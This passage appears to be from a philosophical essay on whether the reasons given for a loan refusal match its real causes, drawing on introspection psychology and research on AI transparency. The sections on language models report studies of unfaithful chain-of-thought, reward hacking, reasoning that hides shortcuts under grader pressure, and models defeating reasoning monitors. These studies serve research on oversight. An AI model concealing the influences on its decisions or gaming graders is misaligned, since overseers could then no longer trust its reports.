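Luhmann replied to this kind of theory that nobody can communicate sincerity, because insisting that you mean what you say gives others a reason to doubt it. He also denied that communication aims at agreement, since people can continue from a "no" as easily as from a "yes". Both points seem right, but Habermas could accept much of both. He held that speakers can defend their claims to truth and rightness by argument, whereas only their later conduct can show whether they were sincere. He also doesn't have to say that most bank letters are honest,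 because his theory is about what people claim when they speak, and those claims may often be false.

Fenoglio makes a related objection to Luhmann and Esposito. In his view, they explain how a program's output can become part of communication, but not what makes one output correct or justified and another not. He turns to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who argues that people who assert something commit themselves to it, so others may ask for their reasons and hold them to the consequences. Fenoglio thinks that today's programs make no such commitments, however capable they are, and that people bear all the responsibility. If he is right, the people who let the program write to Ana have to answer for what it told her about her job, even if the program didn't mean anything by it.

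### Waiting for contradictions

A follower of Luhmann can answer that communication has its own way of dealing with falsehoods, without examining anyone's thoughts. What the bank says now limits what it can say later. If Ana learns that Ben got his loan after six months in a new job, she can ask the bank about this, and it must then withdraw its explanation or invent an exception. A journalist might compare fifty refusal letters. A regulator might ask how the scoring works, and a true answer would contradict the letters. A bank that expects such comparisons has a reason to be truthful from the start.

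This is the best reply a Luhmannian can give, and much of it is true. People usually catch liars by comparing statements. Even Ana was only comparing the officer's message with his letter. A Luhmannian can add that different parts of society test statements in different ways. According to Keenan and Sokol, Luhmann thought science sorts statements into true and false, while the law sorts events into legal and illegal. What an explanation has to achieve would then depend on who asks for it and in what setting.

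But comparing a bank's statements helps only people who can see more than one of them. Luhmann wrote that legal argument can only try "to avoid visible inconsistencies", and a bank that writes to each applicant privately can hide most of its inconsistencies. A false explanation may also be consistent. For example, the bank might lend only to people who have been in their jobs for two years or live outside the listed postcodes, but tell Ana only about the job condition. Her new job would then have made a difference, but the letter would hide the postcode rule. If two statements do conflict, the conflict alone doesn't show which of them is false. Ana may also learn the truth only after waiting two years.

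If an explanation only has to keep communication going, it is also hard to see why a contradiction should count against it, since contradictions give people more to discuss. Contradictions matter because contradictory statements can't both be true. The reply therefore describes well how people discover that an explanation was false, but it relies on a concern for truth that Esposito's condition leaves out.

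Esposito takes falsehood more seriously in her later work. *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026) applies her theory to chatbots that "hallucinate", for example by inventing academic papers. She regards this as a consequence of how chatbots work, not a malfunction, because a chatbot has to answer every request and can't compare its answer with a reality outside its data. She thinks designers can reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

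Esposito advises treating chatbots as we treat people. PubMed, a database of medical research, is a better source for a medical question than the discussion site Reddit, but Reddit is better for gossip. She favours systems that search such sources and link to the documents they used. She writes that choosing a partner we trust makes deception and misunderstanding less likely, though still possible, and doesn't require access to anyone's thoughts. She adds that people still use ordinary search engines when they care who said something and in what words.

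A reference to an invented paper can meet Esposito's 2023 condition, since readers can respond to it, and even argue with it, until they try to find the paper. She treats such inventions as a problem, so she accepts that a communication can work and still be defective. Her remedy suits claims about the world, which readers can check by following a link, but it helps less with a program's explanation of its own decision. Ana can look up an article that the bank's program cites, but somebody has to examine or test the program to find out why it refused her.

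### Advice for designers

The legal scholar Bernard Keenan and the computer scientist Kacper Sokol use Luhmann's theory to advise people who build explanation programs. Such a program has to select information, because most people would learn nothing from a full record of a model's operations. It also has to select an utterance, such as a chart, a sentence or a counterfactual. Designers can plan both selections, but understanding depends on the recipient and on the institution in which she uses the explanation. No single true explanation would therefore suit everyone.

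They conclude that, in practice, designers should plan for follow-up questions. A recipient may ask why the program chose one option over another, or what goal it was serving, perhaps long after the decision. Existing explanation programs are mostly one-sided, since neither the program nor the model it explains can revise its output in response to a good objection. Designers therefore have to build in whatever ways of continuing the exchange they want people to have. They should also find out how an organisation made and reviewed its decisions before it had the model, and whom a change would affect.

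Keenan and Sokol's main example is medicine. Doctors who used Sepsis Watch, a program that predicts sepsis, told a researcher that they wanted to understand the causes behind its predictions. Nobody could interpret the model, so its developers concentrated on showing that it worked and fitting it into the hospital's existing working relationships. Doctors already treat blood tests much the same way. They rarely ask how the machine reaches its result, because the manufacturer, the certifying body and the technician who inspects it have taken responsibility for its reliability.

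From this they derive four steps for introducing a model:

1. Design for the procedures that the organisation already has.
2. Find out where in those procedures a model would be useful.
3. Fit the explanations to the questions that people there will ask.
4. Keep the existing division of risk and responsibility in place.

They would also prefer tools that help doctors explore a case and test their own ideas, rather than tools that give a conclusion and then a justification for it.

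This advice is sensible, and most of it would be even if Luhmann were wrong about communication. The blood test also shows how much the advice depends on truth. Doctors can do without an explanation because other people have checked the machine's results against samples whose contents they knew. If nobody had done this, the certificates would be worthless, even though they would reassure the doctors just as well.

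Keenan and Sokol warn that post-hoc methods often produce plausible explanations without any guarantee that these are correct, and that such explanations may mislead people. This warning is in tension with their account of Luhmann. On that account, all communication is in a sense "productive misunderstanding", and a communication succeeds if people accept it as a basis for more communication, so a misleading explanation can be very productive.

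They also draw on work by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues to distinguish science from legal disputes. Scientists explaining something to one another generally want the same thing, whereas the parties to a dispute each prefer the explanation that helps their own side. In a dispute, designers therefore can't assume that whoever selects an explanation program will look for the most truthful one. A hospital and its doctors both want the patient to recover, so both benefit from finding out when a program is wrong. Ana's bank, however, chooses the program that explains its refusals to her, and it saves money if she stops asking.

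## Whether stated reasons match what produced the decision

Even a loan officer who wants to be honest with Ana may give her the wrong reason, because he can be mistaken about why he refused her. Psychologists test how well people know their own reasons by secretly controlling something that influences their choices and then asking them to explain those choices. Computer scientists run similar tests on language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer.

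### The stocking experiment

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the most famous of these tests. Under the pretence of a consumer survey, the researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected them, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a madman.

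Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They also found it with 378 people and four different nightgowns.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised how often students gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. When the experimenters asked why Tide had come to mind, students said that it is the best-known detergent, that their mother uses it, or that they like the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

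People also blame things that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film no lower than other students did, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

### Guessing at one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their choices not by looking inward but by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have asked herself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that her worst enemies weren't at this one. Likewise, people would explain their preference for a stocking by its knit rather than its place on the table, because only the knit seems a plausible reason.

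If this is right, an outsider who knows only the general circumstances should be able to explain a choice as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to judge an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. They varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participants expected to meet her. The participants rated the applicant and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would influence their own judgments.

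The table shows how closely the participants' reports matched the factors' real effects, and how closely they matched the outsiders' guesses. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Rating | Reports and real effects | Reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

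The participants were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good credentials make a person seem intelligent. But the outsiders were just as accurate. For the other ratings, the participants' reports mostly didn't match what had influenced those ratings, yet they agreed with what the outsiders would have said.

This experiment is the closest of these to Ana's case, since a loan officer also judges a stranger from a file. It suggests that he will describe his reasons correctly if he was influenced by what everyone expects to influence a loan officer, and incorrectly if he was influenced by something else. He would mention her debts in both cases, and Ana could have got that explanation from anyone by asking why banks refuse people.

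### Causes of a choice and reasons for it

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The people who denied that position mattered may have been afraid of looking silly. A factor that doubles the frequency of an answer may be only one of several causes, so a student who said he thought of Tide because his mother uses it could have been naming a more important one. Nisbett and Wilson also said people might identify their reasons more accurately if someone coached them, or interrupted them while they were still deciding.

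Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five factors. Each participant also read only one version of the file, so nobody can tell how the spilled coffee affected any particular woman's rating. Critics who reanalysed the data thought that Nisbett and Bellows had used the wrong statistical tests and that participants did have some access to what had influenced them.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubted that position itself caused people to choose the last pair of stockings. People may have examined the pairs from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it was as good as the one before. They would then have ended up with the rightmost pair, and would have been correct to deny that its position mattered to them.

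A commentary published with the article by Newell and Shanks asks why, in that case, nobody mentioned this rule. It suggests that the experiment practically invited people to make something up. Because the stockings were identical, any reason that cited a difference in quality had to be wrong. People who have a reason for a choice may be much better at reporting it, just as they are better at judging colours in daylight than in the dark. But it is hard to design an experiment in which people have a reason and the experimenter knows what it is. Sher and Winkielman (2014), who also commented on the article, thought it understated the evidence for unconscious influences.

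The distinction between motivating and explanatory reasons suggests a further defence of the people in the survey. Suppose the last pair's position alone made a woman think it had a finer knit, and she chose it for the knit. The knit was her motivating reason, just as Desdemona's supposed infidelity was Othello's. She was wrong about the stockings and did not know what had caused her impression, but she was right about her reason. Now suppose another woman took the last pair without thinking about its knit, and came up with the knit when the interviewer asked. Her stated reason played no part in her choice. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because nobody recorded what the women were thinking before they chose.

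*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection. On this view, people can know how they decided without knowing what made them decide that way.

This would not reassure Ana much. Suppose the officer finds her debts alarming only because she lives in a neighbourhood he dislikes. He is right to say he refused her because of her debts, and he may sincerely deny that her address mattered. But he would have approved Ben, who lives across the river, with the same debts, and Ana would want to know that.

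### Swapped photographs

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which of the 52 people it influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who gave a reason that could not be true. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. They thought many people cited that work but no research programme was pursuing it.

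In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter then laid both photographs face down and used a card trick to slide across the one the participant had not chosen. The participant picked it up and explained why they had chosen that woman.

Johansson and colleagues excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants with unlimited time to look noticed more swaps than those with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone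 had switched the pictures.

Participants explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the choices they had made. Some referred to features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman would say she had chosen the woman in the picture for her dark hair. Others described the face they had actually chosen, praising a smile when the woman in the picture they now held looked solemn. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", would have suited either woman.

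The same group had found similar results in three earlier experiments on a computer screen, in which people noticed 19% of swaps between abstract patterns, 32% between women's faces and 37% between men's faces. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom later found that people often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so.

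Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the card trick, but for some of the choices an interviewer guided participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. Participants noticed 80% of the swaps in those cases. This is what we would expect if people have some access to their decisions but seldom use it, a possibility Nisbett and Wilson had left open when they mentioned coaching.

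A participant who fails to notice a swapped photograph may still have known why she made her original choice. She may have picked the blonde woman for her smile, known that this was the reason, and forgotten two seconds later which face it was. Since experimenters usually hand over the picture that was chosen, the one in her hand is good evidence that she chose the other woman, and she looks for a reason that fits it. Her explanation is false, but it explains a choice she never made, so it tells us little about what she would have said if the experimenter had handed her the right picture.

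A later experiment also suggests that people keep track of their choices partly by monitoring their own movements, as well as by looking at what they get. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected a face they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement. Choice blindness may therefore depend as much on how people monitor their actions as on how well they know their reasons.

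Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, that if people sound the same when they invent a reason as when they report one, perhaps they are usually inventing. The similarity makes how people sound a poor test of whether they are inventing, but it doesn't show how often they do it, just as a forged banknote that nobody can tell from a real one doesn't show that most banknotes are forged. So even if the officer is completely sincere, Ana can't tell whether he is right about his reasons from how sure he sounds or how much detail he gives.

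### Language models and hints

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought, often several pages long, before they give an answer. This text affects the answer, because the model produces its answer partly from what it has already written. But the text can leave out other things that affected the answer, so it may be an incomplete record of how the model reached it.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually used. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that this reasoning is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior. Some edit the chain of thought. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes 2023 experiments in which Tamera Lanham and others cut the text short or inserted mistakes.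 Models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests they did not always depend on the steps they had written.

Others plant something that will influence the answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with the word pairs. In another experiment from 2023, Miles Turpin and others gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for the next question too, but justified it with an argument about the question's subject. The people who chose the last pair of stockings had similarly cited its merits rather than its position.

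In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a larger test of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Its researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were open, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and others were hidden in the formatting or in data that came with the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers took this as evidence that it had used the hint, and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

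Only the hint changes between the two versions of the question, so the design is close to Woodward's test and gives good evidence that the hint made a difference. But the percentages describe early 2025, and both models are now well out of date.

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued later that year that a chain of thought can be highly informative even if it is unfaithful in this sense. A model can follow a simple hint without writing any reasoning about it. If a task is so hard that the model has to work it out in writing, the text is much more likely to include the important steps. This is a good reason not to apply the 25% figure to every kind of task. That reason is weaker in Ana's case, because "lives in a listed postcode" is a very simple hint.

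Models' stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested models on ordinary questions and looked for cases where they gave the same answer to contradictory questions, with different reasoning for each. If a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, something other than the stated facts about the rivers must be affecting at least one answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

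*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open-weight models (ones anybody can download), describes a comparison that also found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones. That comparison covered only hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion. Other research suggests that a model's faithfulness depends partly on the task.

A reasoning model writes two texts, the chain of thought and the answer that the user reads. *Lie to Me* mentions evidence that the chain of thought may be more faithful than the answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies how the two diverge in open-weight models. If Ana's bank used a reasoning model, the chain of thought might mention her postcode while the letter mentioned only her debts. Someone at the bank could discover the omission by reading the chain of thought, but Ana could not.

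### Carrying the one

Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared what a model wrote about its method with what happened inside it. The researchers traced how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, also an older model, affected one another while it added 36 and 59. The model used two sets of features at the same time, rather than the method children learn at school. One set estimated the approximate total, while the other determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Only one number close to the estimate ends in 5, so the model answered 95.

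When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Most people would explain the sum this way. Presumably the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add by whatever method produced the right numbers.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory fits the model well. The model's explanation matched what an outsider would have guessed and did not depend on observing its own workings. Although the explanation misdescribed how the model reached its answer, it correctly showed that 36 and 59 make 95. In that respect the model did better than the people in the stocking experiment, whose reasons did not support their choice.

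### Reasons written for a grader

Training can change what a model writes about its reasons, sometimes unintentionally. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presents Google's safety work on its current model, describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the trainers did not intend. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results, but doesn't work on anything else.

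The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end as at the start (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

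Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. The penalty on the reasoning therefore likely caused the decline in mentions. This was only one small run, not part of any production model, and even at the end the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts.

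The model may not have intended to hide anything. Training strengthens whatever behaviour gets a better grade. When a grader penalises mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning, a model can get a better grade by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and the grader can't distinguish between the two. In this run, writing less about shortcuts was evidently easier to learn.

People who have to justify themselves are under similar pressure. If a bank manager reprimands loan officers who mention neighbourhoods, fewer files will mention them, but the manager won't know whether officers have stopped considering neighbourhoods or only stopped writing about them. The imaginary program that wrote Ana's letters to minimise complaints would learn in the same way, because complaints would penalise unwelcome reasons and the program could avoid them by giving a more welcome reason for the same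 refusal.

An audience can also reward accurate explanations, if it knows what influenced the decision. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model to say when a cue in the question had influenced it. This raised the share of cases in which it mentioned the cue from 8% to 42%. The share rose to 94% after further training on tasks in which following a cue earned a high score. By then, 6% of the model's responses exploited a cue without mentioning it, compared with 88% for a model that had not had the first round of training. The figure was 99% with another method, which was meant to make the model less susceptible to cues.

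These results show that a model can learn to disclose what influenced its decisions. But the researchers had planted the cues, so they knew which admissions were true and could train the model on those. A bank's customers don't know what influenced the decisions about them, so they can reward an explanation only for seeming right.

thezvi's review *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, because it wants that reasoning to remain useful for detecting misbehaviour. According to the review, Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat such monitors if it has an incentive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, which fits METR's argument. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what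 they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test did not exist yet.

### Omitted causes, false causes and wrong methods

These experiments show three different failures, which people often call "unfaithful" without distinguishing them. An explanation can omit a cause, as when a model used a hint and didn't mention it. It can name a false cause, as when people blamed the power saw for ratings it had not affected. Or it can describe a method that wasn't used, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when explaining how it got a sum right. An explanation may fail in more than one of these ways. Someone who attributes her choice to the knit of the stockings omits the effect of their position, and may also be naming a false cause.

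Describing the wrong method weakens the reasons view least. A person who reads the explanation about carrying the 1 can check every step and object if one is wrong. She also learns what the answer depends on, since changing either number changes the total. The explanation is false only about the mechanism, which the reasons view does not require anyone to disclose. If Ana's bank computed her score of 45 by a roundabout method but told her it had subtracted 20 and 15 from 80, she would lose nothing as long as the two methods always gave the same result.

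An engineer who believes a model adds the way a schoolchild does would expect it to handle numbers of any length, and could be badly wrong. So people who have to predict how a decision-maker will behave in new cases have a reason to care about its method, even if someone who received one correct answer does not.

Every explanation leaves out most of the causal history, as Lewis pointed out, and nobody minds that the bank's letter doesn't mention the electricity supply. An omission matters if the missing factor made a difference to the decision and the recipient would have disputed it, as Ana would dispute the postcode penalty, because people can't dispute a factor they don't know about.

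A defender of the reasons view can say that Ana should ask follow-up questions, as Keenan and Sokol recommend, including about her address if she suspects that it counted against her. Such questions will bring out a cause that the decider knows about and has left unsaid, but they are much less use if the decider doesn't know about it. When Nisbett and Wilson's interviewer asked about position, virtually everyone sincerely denied that it had affected them. In the detergent experiment, about a third of the students said, when asked, that the word pairs had probably influenced them, but for some words more students reported an influence than the pairs could have influenced.

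Naming a false cause does the most damage. The reasons view relies on people to test an explanation by understanding it, answering it and contesting it. But if Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, people often explain their decisions by asking what would sound plausible, and listeners judge those explanations by the same standard. A false reason will then pass the test because it sounds plausible, which is also why the decider gave it. Google's result suggests that training can similarly make a model's statements suit whoever grades them while its behaviour stays the same or gets worse.

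A mismatch between the stated reasons and the actual causes does limited damage when the recipient can check the decision itself. In Anthropic's test, a model sometimes wrote a long argument for a wrong answer that it had taken from a hint. A reader who knew the subject could have refuted the argument and rejected the answer without learning about the hint. Readers can check a proof in the same way, and perhaps some legal judgments. In such cases the stated reasons have to support the conclusion, and it doesn't matter much where the conclusion came from.

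A loan refusal is different because Ana usually has no single right answer to check it against. The bank may lend to one person with her debts and refuse another without making a mistake in either case. If the officer wrongly believes that her debts caused the refusal, she can pay them off and reapply, and he may then refuse her again, sincerely believing that her savings are too low.

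## Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

A loan officer may be wrong about why he refused Ana, but banks have long let loan officers decide as long as they could write down a sensible reason. If a program can supply an equally sensible reason, it may seem unfair to demand more of it. Esposito hints at this complaint when she points out that people explain themselves without anyone inspecting their neurons. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) develops the complaint into an argument that critics of opaque programs apply a double standard.

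### The double-standard argument

Zerilli and colleagues favour some right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to the demand to see a program's "innards". In 2018, for example, a committee of the British House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could explain its decisions fully and satisfactorily, even if that delayed the use of neural networks. Judges don't have to meet this requirement. A judge can say how much weight she gave to a defendant's age, but not how her brain arrived at that weight. Higher courts also seldom overrule a trial judge's impression that a witness was lying.

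The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. Zerilli and colleagues think the last kind is right for decisions about people. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, a description of her brain states would add nothing that her friends want to know. The equivalent for a program might be a list of how much each factor counted, or a statement of what would have to change to get a different result.

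Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to demand that opaque AI systems be more transparent.

The evidence for the first premise comes largely from psychology, including the experiments in which people explained choices they had not made. The philosopher Uwe Peters objects that Zerilli and colleagues start from findings that people are frequently mistaken about their motives but conclude that human decisions are no more transparent than a program's. An officer who is often wrong about his reasons may still be right about them most of the time. Even Nisbett and Bellows found that people knew what had influenced their ratings of an applicant's intelligence.

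The second premise assumes that we accept the reasons people give, and we usually do, but only until we have grounds to doubt them. If Ana learned that the officer's letter hid his real reason, she would not excuse him just because human brains are opaque. The argument is therefore much stronger against people who want to see every weight in a network than against people who want to know which factors actually affected the decision.

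Zerilli and colleagues allow some exceptions. They think parole decisions call for more openness than film recommendations, whoever makes them, and they would probably accept a stricter standard for programs that could be far more accurate and less biased than people. They are not persuaded by the argument that one program may decide millions of cases, since a supreme court's ruling can also bind a whole country.

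### The illusion of understanding people

People may demand less of human deciders because they think they already understand them. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked online participants how well they understood how a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist makes a decision, or how an algorithm makes the same decision. Some rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away. Others first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know. Each average rating comes from about 100 people.

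| Decision | Decider | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Risk of reoffending | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video job interview | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Video job interview | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered the ratings for people much more than the ratings for algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly because we imagine how we would decide and assume others do the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that it is very hard. Among those told it was easy, explaining lowered the ratings by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told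 it was hard, the ratings fell by only 0.48 for the judge and by 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist also overestimated their understanding of radiologists much less.

These experiments measured how well people thought they understood a decision, but did not test whether they could predict a recruiter's choices better than an algorithm's. After trying to explain the decisions, participants still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher, and some of that difference may be justified. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, suggests that people can also trust a judge because she has succeeded in a long and competitive career. People could trust a program with a good record for the same reason.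 Bonezzi and colleagues warn against holding opaque but more accurate algorithms to a higher standard than people, and Young replies that someone first has to show that the algorithms are more accurate.

If we do overestimate how well we understand people, we could respond by asking more of people instead of less of programs. For example, a second officer could review refusals without seeing the applicants' addresses.

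### Three replies

Hill grants for the sake of argument that programs are as transparent as people, but disputes the second premise because of what the hidden part of a decision might contain. He argues that human brains evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so their hidden processes are fairly stable, much alike from person to person, and comparatively safe. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill mentions the fear that an AI system might follow its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do. He also has the more ordinary worry that programs will invent new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them. He says we should be just as wary of a new kind of human whose minds varied as much, so his view is not a prejudice against machines.

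This seems partly right for lending. A bank knows that officers may dislike an applicant's accent or neighbourhood, so it knows what to look for. A program might mark people down for a combination of details that no auditor would think of checking. But Hill makes human opacity sound more familiar than it is, since Nisbett and Wilson could not reliably predict what would influence their own participants. Familiar prejudices also still harm the people they affect. Hill's argument mainly supports having experts test programs thoroughly before anyone uses them, which the bank could do without telling Ana anything.

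The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe two kinds of case that justify a higher standard. In the first, we need to know about the system's design. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor sent wrong readings to the software that adjusted the aircraft's angle. The investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would be true in Dennett's sense, but it would leave this out. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the design of a brain can matter too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But we can examine and change a program's design far more easily than a brain's, so we are more responsible for it.

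In the second kind of case, there are no reasons that anyone could state. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a complicated arithmetical combination of pixel values that matches nothing people have a word for. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that we can't attribute a belief to the network if we can't say what the belief is about, so we have to explain the network's output by its design.

The case of the aircraft is convincing, but it concerns engineers looking for a fault. The second argument helps Ana less, because if nobody can put a network's reasons into words, a description of its layers won't tell her why it refused her. Her bank might do better to avoid such a network, or to test it by changing facts she understands, such as her debt. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without pursuing it, that people, unlike programs, have a right to privacy. A bank can test its program as often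 as it likes, but it may not search an officer's private messages just because a customer wants an explanation.

Another reply is that deciders owe due consideration to the people they decide about. On this view, a bank must attend to the facts that bear on Ana's application and have good grounds for the weight it gives them. If its managers don't know what their program responds to, they can't tell whether they have done this, however plausible the letter she receives. An officer who refuses her on a hunch also fails to give her due consideration. This reply therefore holds people and programs to the same standard, and it explains why the bank, and not only Ana, needs to know what affected the decision.

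### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters argues that the comparison between people and machines overlooks what people do when they give a reason. He doesn't claim that human decisions are always more transparent, or that people decide better. He draws on philosophers who think that when people state their own beliefs or reasons, they are often regulating themselves as well as reporting. Someone who says she believes the shop is shut is then obliged to say so if asked, and others may criticise her if she goes there to shop. Because she tries to live up to what she said, her statement can become more accurate afterwards. These philosophers call this mindshaping.

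Suppose a manager named Ruth rejects Omar, who has two years' experience, and says the job needs three. The real reason is that his accent put her off, although she doesn't know this. A week later Lena applies with the same qualifications and experience, but Ruth likes the way she speaks. If Ruth wants to hire Lena, a colleague who remembers Omar will ask what has changed. Ruth can't comfortably ignore what she said about Omar, but she can turn Lena down, reopen his application, or name a difference between them that she is willing to stand by in future.

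Now suppose the firm uses a neural network, and a separate program such as LIME explains its results. The network rejects Omar because of his postcode, and the explanation program reports that his short experience counted most. The next week the network accepts Lena, and the explanation program attributes the result to her references. Its report about Omar had no effect on how the network treated Lena. Peters thinks this lack of effect is part of the purpose of such systems. The firm uses the network because it finds patterns that nobody has written down. If the explanation program dictated which factors the network could use, the firm would lose that advantage and might as well use the explanation program to make the decisions.

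A false explanation of the network stays false until a programmer notices it. If a surrogate model indicates that a program predicts rearrest from age when it really uses ethnicity, the program will go on using ethnicity. But a parole officer who sincerely cites age may start to rely on it. Peters concludes that programs that give human-style reasons can mislead people even about their future decisions, because people assume that whoever gives a reason will try to keep to it.

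The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If Ruth rejects Omar because "the job needs three years' experience", her reason also applies to Lena and everyone else with less, even if Ruth was thinking only of Omar. By giving it, she commits herself, at least provisionally, to treating them alike. A firm that rejects Omar without giving a reason remains free to hire Lena, which helps explain why institutions sometimes prefer not to give reasons. Juries give verdicts without reasons, and the American Supreme Court usually gives none when it declines to hear a case.

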